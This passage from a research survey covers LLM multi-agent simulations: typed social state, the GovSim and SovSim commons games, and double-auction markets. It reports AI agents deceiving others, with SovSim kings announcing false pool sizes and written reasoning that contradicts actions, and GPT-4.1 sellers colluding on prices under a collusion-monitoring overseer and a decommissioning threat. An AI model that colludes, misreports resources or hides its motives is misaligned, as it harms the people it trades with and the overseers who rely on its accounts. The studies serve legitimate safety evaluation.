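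Another language model scored both the open-field system and BookWorld, which has fixed fields, on a scale from 0 to 100. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the open-field system scored 79 for updating characters' profiles faithfully, compared with 37 for BookWorld, but the difference in the accuracy of the global world state was only 55 to 50. With GPT-5.3, the profile scores were 78 and 41, and both systems scored 51 for world state. BookWorld also updates fewer parts of a profile, so the open choice of fields may not explain the gain in profile scores. The results suggest that open fields can recover some richness in the characters, but the model still has to keep the extra fields correct.

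### Respect on a scale from 0 to 10

Game designers have put social facts into typed variables for years, though such facts may seem the hardest to represent this way. *Slice of Life* (Treanor, Samuel and Nelson, 2025) describes a game set in a pizzeria, where the player steers conversations to change how the characters feel about one another. The state stores each character's friendship, attraction and respect towards every other character as numbers from 0 to 10, so Olivia's respect for her boss Keith can differ from his respect for her. The state also holds relationships, traits and a dated record of past acts, so a rule can check whether somebody has been rude to a colleague in the last four time steps.

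Characters can act with one of four intentions: to be kind, be rude, flirt or impress. For each intention, code adds up the weights of the rules that apply:

V = Σ wᵢ · 1[condition i holds]

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The inclination to be rude falls by 3 if the other person is family. It rises by 2 if a customer approaches an employee who is on a break. If the customer is also the employee's relative, the two rules together lower it by 1. The same state always leads to the same choice, because the code breaks ties by choosing the first action on the list.

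*Slice of Life* has fewer than 200 such rules, whereas an earlier game, *Prom Week*, had thousands. Treanor and colleagues kept the new schema small partly because they suspected that *Prom Week*'s large schema had made that game harder to write and play. But a small schema loses distinctions. If Alice's respect for Bob falls to 3, the number alone does not show whether she dislikes his manners or thinks he will not pay his debts.

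In the game, code chooses each act and a language model then writes the dialogue, which never changes the state. The designers generated the same five-line conversation with three different prompts. The first prompt contained little more than the setting and the previous lines, and a character called Claire said goodbye warmly in a turn that the code had marked as rude. The second included the social facts and the reasons for her choice, and she sounded rude. The third added instructions about style, and Claire mentioned that it was Tuesday while the other character, Simon, praised the weather, although the game tracks neither the day nor the weather. The designers generated only one conversation per prompt, with an old model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, so the example shows that such errors can happen but not how often.

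The one-way arrangement keeps invented facts out of the state, but it also keeps out everything else the characters say. In the first version, Claire suggested that she and Simon might talk again sometime. Simon could take that as an invitation, but the game doesn't record it. Treanor and colleagues contrast their design with Smallville, a simulated town where the characters' generated text becomes part of their memory, so an invitation can affect what they do later.

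Social rules also fix in advance which norms can exist. The characters in *Slice of Life* can act against a norm if other rules outweigh it, but they cannot invent a new one. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (2025) argues for simulations in which agents negotiate new norms and change their roles.

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a compromise between fixed rules and free text. Code allows an action only when its local preconditions hold, so agents can exchange energy only with someone nearby. But agents can also write lasting texts that others can pick up, edit or destroy, and some of these texts record norms and claims about institutions. The code tracks where each text is without interpreting it. An agent can therefore announce a new law in words the designer never anticipated, but the law has force only if other agents read and follow it.

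### Typing a promise

A field marked "kept" or "broken" is not enough to represent a promise. A usable record would also include who made the promise, to whom, what they promised and by when, along with rules for ending the promise. *Empty Commitments* (2026) traces this idea to earlier research on software agents, which gave commitments a formal life cycle and distinguished what agents can promise for themselves from what they can promise for others. A promise can also be defective from the start because the speaker cannot carry it out.

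If Bob promises to mend Alice's roof, Alice can release him from the promise but Carol can't. In the scripted workplace chats of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models and those that reason before answering dropped promises when anybody told them to. A field that records only whether a promise was kept or broken would make the smaller models look reliable and miss both groups' mistakes. A coded rule that only Alice can cancel Bob's promise would expose both.

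The terms are harder to type than the status. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, represent a contract as a test of everything that happens:

C(h) = 1 if the history h satisfies the contract, and 0 otherwise

A test written in code can express a conditional promise, such as "Bob mends the roof by Friday, or by Monday if it rains". Someone still has to translate the words into the test, and the promise may not cover every case. If Alice and Bob never agreed what happens when Bob falls ill, a test that returns 0 or 1 will still give an answer for that case.

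Agents that write contracts in prose can include contingency clauses, but they might not do so. Sajja and colleagues had language models negotiate supply contracts in which prices could change and food could spoil. Unless the prompt told them to, the agents did not add contingency clauses that could have improved the contracts. A schema without such clauses would have made little difference to these agents, although other agents might have used the clauses.

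The same promise can be stored as structured data or left in natural language. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies a board game in which players pay a coloured chip to enter each square and can agree to pay for each other. In one version, a model turns the agreement into a list of squares, payers and colours, both players approve the list, and code makes the payments. In another, the negotiation is the contract, and a model rereads it every turn to decide whether it covers the proposed move. The list records the whole agreement if the players only agreed who pays for which square. It could not record a condition such as "if you help me first". The model rereading the negotiation could apply that condition, but it might misjudge whether the condition had been met.

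Typed promises are most useful when the researcher wants to count betrayals. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) limits promises to public announcements in games with exact payoffs, so the researchers can identify each broken promise and calculate who gained from it. This would be difficult with a vague promise to "be fair".

### Four answers to choose from

Fixing the possible actions in advance can change what an experiment measures. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that too many possible actions can lead to implausible behaviour, while too few can prevent the behaviour under study from appearing.

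Lombardi and Lenci (2025), in *Doing Things with Words*, used Concordia to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend. They ran 200 simulations with GPT-4o-mini. In one scenario, one agent asks another, "Can you open the window?", and the researchers varied which of them knew that the handle was broken. If only the listener knows, the listener should explain that the window will not open. If only the speaker knows, the listener should try to open it. In some versions, the agents were also told what the other agent believed.

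Concordia normally lets agents describe their actions freely, but here each agent chose from four answers, so the researchers could easily score each choice against the expected one. Accuracy was low across the tasks, and Lombardi and Lenci conclude that the model did not reliably use beliefs to choose actions.

The four options exclude other sensible responses, such as fetching a screwdriver, opening a door instead, or asking what the speaker meant. When both people know about the broken handle, one version still expects the listener to say that the window will not open. A listener who wanted to repair the handle might understand the speaker but would have no option for that response. The study did not run the same scenarios with free-text actions, so its results don't establish how much the four options contributed to the low scores. A follow-up could let agents answer freely and have people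 classify the answers. That would take more work and introduce disagreements about scoring, but it would reveal responses the researchers had not listed.

In the second half of the experiment, the game master lost information when it described events in prose. After each choice, it wrote a sentence about the event, then worked out the event's effects on both characters. GPT-4o-mini rated how well these effects fitted the scenario, and two human annotators checked the ratings. The average rating was at most 2.11 out of 5. In one case, the game master had a character's belief in its notes but left it out of the event sentence, and the effect it then wrote did not fit the situation. Storing that belief in a field and including it in the prompt for the effects would have kept it available.

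## Common-pool resource simulations

A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as the fish in a lake, that anyone in the group can draw down and that regrows if enough is left. A simulated fishery needs very little typed state, just the amount of fish in the lake and what each person has caught. That is enough to determine whether a group has destroyed the stock its members live on, though it leaves out promises and grudges.

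Common-pool resource simulations matter for AI safety because a group of agents can fail even when no agent was told to do harm. Each agent may pursue an ordinary goal, such as a good income, while their combined choices cause the damage. Testing one agent at a time could miss this. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, to study this kind of failure. Several later simulations reuse or adapt its rules.

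### A month in GovSim

Five agents, normally copies of one model, share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishery scenario, they fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, and each ton earns $1,000. In the pasture scenario, they are shepherds who decide how many flocks to send onto 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare. In the pollution scenario, they own factories on a river, and each pallet of widgets pollutes 1% of the water. The code applies the same arithmetic to all three.

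At the start of each month, every agent privately chooses how much to harvest, from 0 to 100, and code carries out all the choices at once. In the fishery, a mayor then announces what each agent caught, and the agents talk freely as a group. They save what they want to remember for the next month. The prompt gives each agent the goal of earning as much as possible over many months, but leaves out that the simulation stops after 12.

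Write h(t) for the stock at the start of month t and H(t) for the group's total harvest. What is left doubles, up to the capacity:

h(t+1) = min(100, 2 × [h(t) − H(t)])

If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can harvest any more. The sustainable harvest f(t) is the most the group can take without leaving next month's stock smaller than this month's. Because the remainder doubles, f(t) is half the stock. A full lake therefore supports a harvest of 50 tons a month, or 10 tons per person.

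When the agents ask for more fish than the lake contains, code hands out the fish one ton at a time, each to a randomly chosen agent who still wants more, so asking first gives no advantage. Suppose the lake holds 100 tons, four agents ask for 10 tons each, and the fifth asks for 100. The four will almost certainly get their 10 tons each and the fifth will get the other 60, so one agent's greed can empty the lake and end the fishery in a month.

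### Three ways to empty a lake

The table follows the stock in a lake that starts full. Luke is one of the five fishermen.

| What the group does | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes 10 tons a month | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone takes 20 tons | 100 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Luke takes 20 tons every month, the others 10 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0 | – |
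| Luke takes 20 tons once, then everyone asks for 10 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Luke takes 20 tons once, everyone takes 6 the next month, then 10 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The group can sustainably take 50 tons a month, because the 50 left in the lake grow back to 100. At that rate, each agent collects 120 tons over the year. If every agent instead takes 20 tons in the first month, nothing is left to grow back, and each agent's total for the year is 20 tons.

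Simulating the slower failures correctly requires exact bookkeeping. When Luke takes 20 tons every month, the group removes 60, and the lake is empty by the end of the third month. If a game master working in prose left out Luke's extra 10 tons, it would subtract only 50, and the lake would appear full indefinitely.

The group can also agree on a catch limit too late for it to be sustainable. For example, Luke might apologise and everyone might settle on 10 tons each, which is sustainable only when the lake is full. With 80 tons in the lake, the group can take 40 tons in total to hold the stock steady or 30 to restore it.

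### What GovSim measures

Piatti and colleagues report six measures. All of them need exact harvests or stocks, and none requires anyone to interpret what the agents said.

| Measure | Definition | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Last month that starts with more than 5 units | Stock |
| Survival rate | Share of runs with a survival time of 12 | Stock |
| Total gain | Everything an agent harvests, reported as an average per agent | Each agent's harvest |
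| Efficiency | The group's harvest as a share of 600 units (12 months at 50), up to 100% | Total harvest |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality | Each agent's harvest |
| Over-usage | Share of individual harvests above the sustainable level | Stock and each agent's harvest |

With Rᵢ for agent i's total gain and n agents, equality is

e = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ Rᵢ)

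The equality score is 1 whenever all agents get the same amount, even if five agents deplete the lake by taking equal shares. The score is therefore of little use without survival time.

Under the paper's definition of survival, a group that harvests sustainably for 11 months and empties the lake in the twelfth still counts as having survived. Its members would gain 130 tons each, more than the paper's stated maximum of 120.

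Over-usage is the least reliable of the six measures. Coded state gives it exact inputs, but it can still be calculated wrongly. Its formula compares one agent's catch with f(t), the limit for the whole group, but the results make sense only if the catch is compared with a fifth of that limit. The published values also don't follow the formula. Every fishery run with Claude 3 Haiku lasted one month and so contained five harvests, which means over-usage could only be a multiple of 20%, but the reported value is 35.71%.

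### The first results

The models in the 2024 experiments are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times per scenario. Only five models ever kept a resource going for 12 months.

| Survival rate | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
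| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

Most of the others used up the resource in the first month, before any discussion had taken place.

The scenarios share the same dynamics, so differences in their results must come from how the agents handled the stories or from chance, given the small samples. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, whereas the pasture involves both sheep and grass.

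Groups that survived did not always manage the resource well. GPT-4o's fishing groups completed every run but caught only 59% of what the lake could have supplied, compared with 91% for GPT-4-turbo's groups.

The researchers also tested each model's understanding outside the simulation. Llama-3-70B calculated the sustainable catch correctly every time when told to assume that everyone fished equally. When asked only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount just 4% of the time. In the simulation, its groups emptied the lake in the first month, a failure that a test of arithmetic alone would not have predicted.

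In another experiment, a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The newcomer's prompt described it as wanting to make money and not caring whether any fish were left. The fishery still survived every run, but the pasture and the river never did. In these failures, unlike the others, the researchers had given one agent a harmful attitude.

### Removing the discussion

Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four models with the best survival rates. Averaged over their published tables, over-usage rose from about 24% to 45% of harvests, and they describe communication as critical for cooperation. The effect on survival was weaker. Groups without discussion lasted about one month less, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.109).

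That average combines opposite effects. Without communication, GPT-4o's survival time in the pollution scenario fell from 9.2 months to 2.4. In the fishery, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo completed every run without communication, and Qwen-110B lasted longer without it (10.2 months against 6.6). A resource can survive overuse by some agents if others take less than their share.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang et al., 2026) explains why copies of one model can have trouble coordinating when they don't communicate. An agent that tries to predict its neighbours mostly repeats its own reasoning, so all of them may change course in the same way at once. If two copies choose independently between two jobs, using the same probabilities, the chance that they pick different jobs is at most one half.

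In a fishery, five agents can all safely make the same choice if it is 10 tons each, but they can also all make the same mistake. Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim without discussion and changed only the steps that a model writes out before acting. In one version, each agent predicted the others' harvests and responded to its prediction. In the other, each agent worked out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, then took the part that matched its public role. Total gain was 207 in the first version and 400 in the second. The agents exchanged no messages in either version, so discussion is not the only way to coordinate a harvest.

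### What if everyone did that?

Universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. Piatti and colleagues told each agent, in a sentence added to its memory, that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a stated amount. Excluding two cases already at the maximum survival time, groups lasted four months longer on average, and gain rose by 29 units per agent.

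The sentence both encourages moral reflection and supplies the sustainable amount, so some models may have improved because they no longer had to calculate it. This explanation does not fit Llama-3-70B, which could already do the calculation. With the sentence, its fishing groups went from collapsing in the first month to completing every run, so for this model the moral reminder seems to have mattered more than the number. But the same model did not improve in the pasture. Testing the moral question and the number separately would show how much each contributes.

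### The 2025 reproduction

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with eight of the original models, running each setup three times. As in the original study, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o completed every run and the other six failed. GPT-4o's average gain was 71.3 tons, compared with 71.4 in the original.

Universalization helped again, in some cases more than in the original study. With the added sentence, Llama-3-8B completed every run, compared with one in five originally, and GPT-3.5 also completed every run, compared with three in five. Runs with Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B still collapsed in the first month. Among newer models, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded without the sentence, while GPT-4o-mini failed in the first month without it and completed every run with it. In GPT-4o-mini's failed runs, each agent got 20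 tons, which emptied the lake.

The two studies disagree on some of the finer measures. Llama-3-70B's over-usage is 39% in the original and 100% in the reproduction, probably because the studies calculated it differently. Some of the reproduced gains are also impossible. A lake with 100 tons of fish can give five agents at most 20 tons each if it lasts only one month, and the original paper reports exactly 20 in such cases. Curvo and colleagues report averages between 26 and 33 for five models that lasted one month. They may have counted the fish agents requested instead of the fish they received. This does not affect the conclusions about which models survived.

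They also tried Japanese prompts, which made little difference to survival, and a "trash" scenario, in which housemates had to give something up to remove accumulating rubbish. Eight of eleven models completed every run of the trash scenario, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. Some groups discussed taking turns, which the fishing groups never did. Curvo and colleagues describe the scenarios as mathematically equivalent and relate the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A simpler explanation is that the models tend to choose large numbers, which depletes the fish in one scenario and removes more rubbish in the other.

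In mixed groups, one model could sometimes persuade another to limit its catch. When GPT-4o-mini, playing Luke, caught 20 tons, a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposed a 10-ton limit for everyone, and Luke agreed if the others did the same. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent completed every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents in the group, only one run in three lasted the year, and with three or four, the fishery collapsed almost immediately.

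Groups of five GPT-4-turbo agents survived every run, but groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini lasted only 3.7 months on average. In the worked example, if one agent overfishes once and everyone then returns to 10 tons, the lake is empty after four months. This is one possible reason the mixed groups failed early, but the published averages do not show whether it happened.

### SovSim: bosses and kings

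In GovSim, all agents have the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes SovSim, in which one of four agents can have more power than the others. The four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. What they leave doubles each round, up to $120, and the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. An agent normally takes between $0 and $30, in steps of $3.

If agent i takes zᵢ and the group leaves L in the pool, the agent's payoff for the round is

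πᵢ = zᵢ/3 + L/4

Taking another $3 earns an agent $1 but reduces its share of what is left by 75 cents, for a net gain of 25 cents. Each of the other three agents loses 75 cents. The incentive to take more is small but always present, and it is strongest in the last round, when there is no future growth to protect. Unlike GovSim, SovSim shows agents how many rounds remain. It also doesn't let them communicate.

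The game has four versions. In the first, everyone is equal and acts at the same time. In the second, a boss moves last, after seeing what three workers have taken, but has the same $30 limit as they do. In the third, a king moves last and may take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also announces the size of the pool beforehand, and the peasants see only that announcement. The table gives the share of five runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

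| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across eleven models, the survival rate was on average 34.5% lower with a boss than with equal agents, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower when the king also controlled the announcement. The prompts did not ask any agent to be greedy. To test whether the word "king" suggested tyranny, Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels such as "Agent D" for two models. GPT-4o-mini still collapsed in every run and GPT-4o still survived every run, so for these models the powers mattered more than the titles.

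Borah attributes the collapses mainly to the dominant agent, the king. Across six models, the share of the remaining pool that the king took correlated at −0.93 with survival time. Part of this relationship follows from the rules, because a king who takes nearly everything ends the game at once. The peasants also contributed. With a king in the game, GPT-5's peasants took more than their sustainable share in 64% of their decisions, and o4-mini's did so every time. Some may have expected the king to take whatever they left.

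A group can also receive a perfect survival score despite collapsing in the final round. With equal agents, Llama-3.3-70B's groups earned exactly $920 in every run. Eleven rounds at the sustainable limit pay $80 each, and a final round in which all four agents take $30 pays $40, for a total of $920. The agents therefore seem to have emptied the pool in the last round, although the paper reports that they survived all 12.

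Efficiency is highest when the group takes $60 a round, but total payoff is highest when nobody takes anything. GPT-4o's equal groups earned more than Llama's ($1,052 against $920) but had a lower efficiency score (0.81 against 1.00). Researchers can calculate both measures from the exact state, but they still have to decide which one represents success.

The design comes from a laboratory experiment in which 19 human kings took an average of $18.16. In the first round of the simulation, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40, GPT-5's took $25.80 and GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60. The people played only one round, so they had no future harvests to protect, while the models had eleven more rounds to play. This difference makes the larger amounts harder to justify and GPT-4o's similarity to people less meaningful.

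*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) argues that leadership can improve a group's deliberation over a shared resource. By contrast, SovSim's boss and king don't have to persuade followers or face elections, so SovSim's results are more about the power to take resources than about leadership in general.

### Friendly and hostile groups

Whereas SovSim builds power into its code, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) leaves GovSim's code unchanged and uses prompts to change how the agents regard one another. Each prompt includes statements such as "John's attitude score towards Kate is 1", where 1 means kindness and affection and −1 means hostility and resentment. Other versions describe trust or influence (how far agents follow one another's proposals). All relations are mutual,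 and every agent can read all of them.

The researchers tested groups of three and five agents with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, with five runs for each arrangement. In the groups of three, the prompt described every pair of agents. In some groups of five, it described only four pairs, arranged as a chain, a star around one agent, or a tree. These structures did not affect who could talk to whom.

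They combined GovSim's measures into a score from 0 to 100:

S = (2 × survival time + 2 × survival rate + gain + equality + 2 × restraint) / 8

Each part is a percentage of its maximum, and restraint is 100 minus over-usage. The comparison in groups of three was between entirely positive relations and entirely negative ones.

| Difference in score, positive minus negative | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
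|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81.4 | +80.7 | +82.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +68.4 | +39.0 | +78.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +36.8 | +36.5 | +38.1 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +24.7 | +50.2 | −21.1 |

Ten of the twelve differences have 95% intervals above zero. The other two, Qwen's results for attitude and influence, are too uncertain to show a direction. A group that empties the lake in equal shares in the first month scores about 17, and a perfect group scores 100. GPT-4.1's differences are therefore almost as large as the gap between immediate collapse and a perfect year.

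In the groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with friendly relations as with no description, so adding friendly relations does not necessarily improve an ordinary group. The model's large differences in the groups of three may therefore come mostly from hostility lowering the scores. Llama often gained from positive relations, but the amount depended on which pairs the prompt described. For influence, the gain was 41.0 points with a chain, 27.2 with a star and 0.3 with a tree.

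Even when the prompt described all relations as neutral, groups of three scored lower than groups given no description in 11 of 12 comparisons. A researcher who adds a "neutral" relationship field to a simulation and prints it in every prompt may therefore change the harvest without changing the lake's rules.

### Newer models and laws written in code

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, on a version of GovSim. Each of five agents needs 7 units of fish per round. If an agent's catch and savings fall short, code permanently removes the agent from the game.

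In the easiest setting, the lake can supply 50 units a round and the agents need 35. Without any special institutions, 72.5% of 40 runs reached the twelfth round with at least one agent left, and 52.5% did so without anyone starving. Newer models therefore still failed fairly often when there was enough for everyone. The starvation rule makes these figures hard to compare with the 2024 results, and the eight models do not include the strongest available in late 2026.

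In another version, agents could write laws as short Python functions. Code tested each proposed law on a copy of the world and rejected any that created or destroyed money, using the conservation checks described in the section on guarantees. The agents then voted, and code applied every law that won a majority from that round on. A catch limit was therefore binding, unlike an agreement made in GovSim's monthly discussion.

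With these laws, the share of runs without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75.0%. The difference was significant before correction for the study's six comparisons (p = 0.035) but not after (p = 0.211), so the evidence is suggestive at best.

The laws hardly helped when the lake could no longer feed everybody. In the harshest setting, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for four of the five agents, and only 2.5% of groups with laws avoided starvation. Letting the models reason for longer raised this to 27.5%, as did giving the community a treasury of 100 units at the start. All eleven groups that succeeded with longer reasoning had removed members by law, whereas ten of the eleven that succeeded with the treasury kept all five members. Rehm calls the measure "intact-community survival", but a group that exiles a member can still score as intact because only starvation counts as a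 failure.

### Promises, threats and blame

In the original GovSim, code determines how many fish there are, who caught them and when the lake collapses. Promises, threats and blame exist only in the conversation. If an agent announces that Luke must pay a fine, the code has no rule for collecting it, just as *TerraLingua* has no rule for enforcing its written laws.

To study these conversations, Piatti and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to sort each utterance into one of eight categories. Negotiation (persuading, seeking consensus or disagreeing) made up 54% of utterances, information (sharing facts, pointing out problems or proposing solutions) made up 45%, and excusing one's own behaviour or punishing somebody else's made up only 1%. One of the researchers labelled 100 random utterances by hand and agreed with the model's labels on 72%. With that much disagreement, a category as rare as punishment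 could be several times more or less common than reported.

None of the eight categories covers promises. "I'll stick to 10 tons if everyone else does" would probably count as seeking consensus, whether or not the speaker kept to it. To score the promise as kept or broken, the simulation would need to check the next month's catches with a test like the one for contracts in the previous section.

SovSim's announcements are easier to check because the king has to give a number. Code compared that number with the real pool and found a difference in 108 of 115 rounds. Most kings announced less than the true amount, which could persuade peasants to take less and leave more for the king. The comparison doesn't show why an announcement was false. In its three false announcements, o4-mini was wrong by $120 on average, which means it announced an empty pool when the pool was full. That could be an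 extreme lie or a failure to produce a sensible number.

To assess motives, Borah had two people label 360 of the agents' written explanations as concerned with either the group or the agent's own payoff. The two agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But the explanations did not always match the actions that followed. Some of Llama-3.3-70B's kings wrote about balancing extraction with conservation and then took $60, so they would have seemed cooperative if judged only by their explanations.

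Wording can also determine what the code does next. Rehm varied when a law exiling a member would take effect, which changed what voters saw in the preview. The law received 8% of votes in favour when the exile was immediate and the preview named the victim, but 55% when the exile would happen only in a later crisis and the preview therefore showed no effect. Showing voters the full source code did not eliminate the difference, although most of them correctly described the removal in their own words.

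## Market simulations

Simulated markets have several natural benchmarks, whereas a simulated fishery has one, the sustainable catch. This is because economic theory predicts what competing traders should charge and how much they can gain by trading. If the program stores every price, cost and profit exactly, a researcher can calculate how far prices are above the competitive level, how often sellers delivered something worse than they advertised, and how much of the possible gain the traders missed. Researchers use these figures to look for collusion, fraud and inefficiency among language-model agents. The figures are less useful without a benchmark, and the eight-market economy in Simulation Streams had none.

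### How a double auction works

In a double auction, buyers submit bids, the prices they offer to pay, and sellers submit asks, the prices they offer to accept. Each buyer has a private value, which is what the good is worth to that buyer, and each seller has a private cost. The program tracks the highest bid and the lowest ask, and a trade happens when a bid is at least as high as an ask. In a continuous double auction, the form that most stock exchanges use, traders can submit offers at any time.

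If a buyer with value *v* pays price *p* to a seller with cost *c*, the two gains add up to

(v − p) + (p − c) = v − c

The price determines how the buyer and seller share the gain from a trade, but the size of the gain depends only on who trades with whom.

Suppose Alice can bake a loaf for 2 coins and Carol for 6. Bob would pay up to 9 coins for a loaf, and another villager, Dan, up to 5. Each seller has one loaf to sell and each buyer wants one. The competitive price is the price at which buyers want exactly as many loaves as sellers want to sell. At 5.50 coins, only Bob wants to buy and only Alice wants to sell, so Alice sells him one loaf and their total gain is 7 coins. Any price between 5 and 6 gives the same result.

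The auction may turn out differently. In this version, a trade takes place at the price of the offer that was already waiting.

| Turn | Offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carol asks 7 | Lowest ask is 7 |
| 2 | Dan bids 3 | Highest bid is 3 |
| 3 | Bob bids 7 | Bob buys Carol's loaf for 7 |
| 4 | Alice asks 3 | Dan buys Alice's loaf for 3 |

Bob and Dan gain 2 coins each, and Alice and Carol gain 1 each. Everyone is better off and no coins are missing, but the total gain is 6 coins out of a possible 7, because Carol used 6 coins' worth of effort to bake a loaf that Alice could have baked for 2. The market's efficiency, its share of the possible gain, is 6/7, or 86%. Code can calculate this because it stores all four private numbers, and no trader can see all four.

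### Sellers who can message one another

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sellers would collude. Five buyers and five sellers, all language models, traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and nobody could trade more than one lot per round. At the end of each round, code matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set the price of each trade halfway between the bid and the ask.

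In the standard version, each seller ran on GPT-4.1 and could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The researchers compared this with a version without messages, and with groups in which some or all of the sellers ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To put pressure on the sellers, they also added a note in which the chief executive threatened to decommission a seller that did not maintain healthy margins, and a language-model overseer that read the messages for signs of collusion. If the overseer gave its highest score, code limited all later messages to five characters.

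Code calculated the asks, how similar they were, the trade prices and the profits. GPT-4.1-mini scored each seller's private reasoning for coordination on a scale of 1 to 4, without reading the seller's messages.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and executive's note | $96.26 | $378 |
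| Messages, overseer and note | $96.16 | $450 |

When sellers could send messages, their coordination scores and asks were higher, and their asks became more similar over time. GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude sellers, which lowered their asks more readily to get a trade.

The higher prices did not make the sellers richer, because high asking prices mostly prevented trades. Dividing total profit by the average profit per lot suggests that the sellers sold roughly 43 of a possible 150 lots with messages, 79 without messages, and 23 with the executive's note.

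The weakest part of the study is its benchmark. Supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, because all five sellers want to sell and all five buyers want to buy. Agrawal and colleagues use the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. At the average price of $96, the sellers got more of the gain than the buyers, which could also result from tougher bargaining. A sixth seller would have made $80 a clear benchmark, because the seller left without a buyer would have a reason to undercut the others until the price fell that far.

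The pressure conditions are also hard to interpret. The researchers acknowledge that a seller might have held out for a higher price without coordinating with anyone, because the executive's note told each seller that management was tracking its average price. The overseer's effect reflects both a warning and the loss of a usable message channel.

### Model traders and human traders

Experiments that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962 provide a sharper benchmark. Smith showed that people who know only their own values or costs can find the competitive price by trading. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated one of these experiments with language models.

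The market has 11 buyers and 11 sellers, whose values and costs run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers can trade without a loss, so theory predicts six trades at that price. In each of five rounds, code picks one agent at a time at random, up to 300 times. It accepts an offer only if it improves on the best existing one or completes a trade. The agents can't send messages.

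The researchers measure how far prices stray from the prediction with

α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀

where P₀ is $2.00 and σ₀ is the standard deviation of trade prices around it. A perfect market would score 0.

| Traders | α, round 1 | α, round 5 | Trades, round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's human traders | 11.8 | 3.5 | 6 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 6.2 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 3.5 | 67% |
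| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 4.1 | 72% |

The model figures are averages of ten runs, while the human figures come from a single session. Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, moved steadily towards the competitive price the way people did.

GPT-5.4 did badly because its agents rarely accepted an available price. They usually improved on the best offer by one cent and waited until the gap between bids and asks had almost closed. Closing a one-dollar gap this way takes 100 offers, so many rounds ended before profitable trades could happen. A limit above 300 turns might have raised its efficiency, though Struski and colleagues point out that a slow market also wastes gains along the way.

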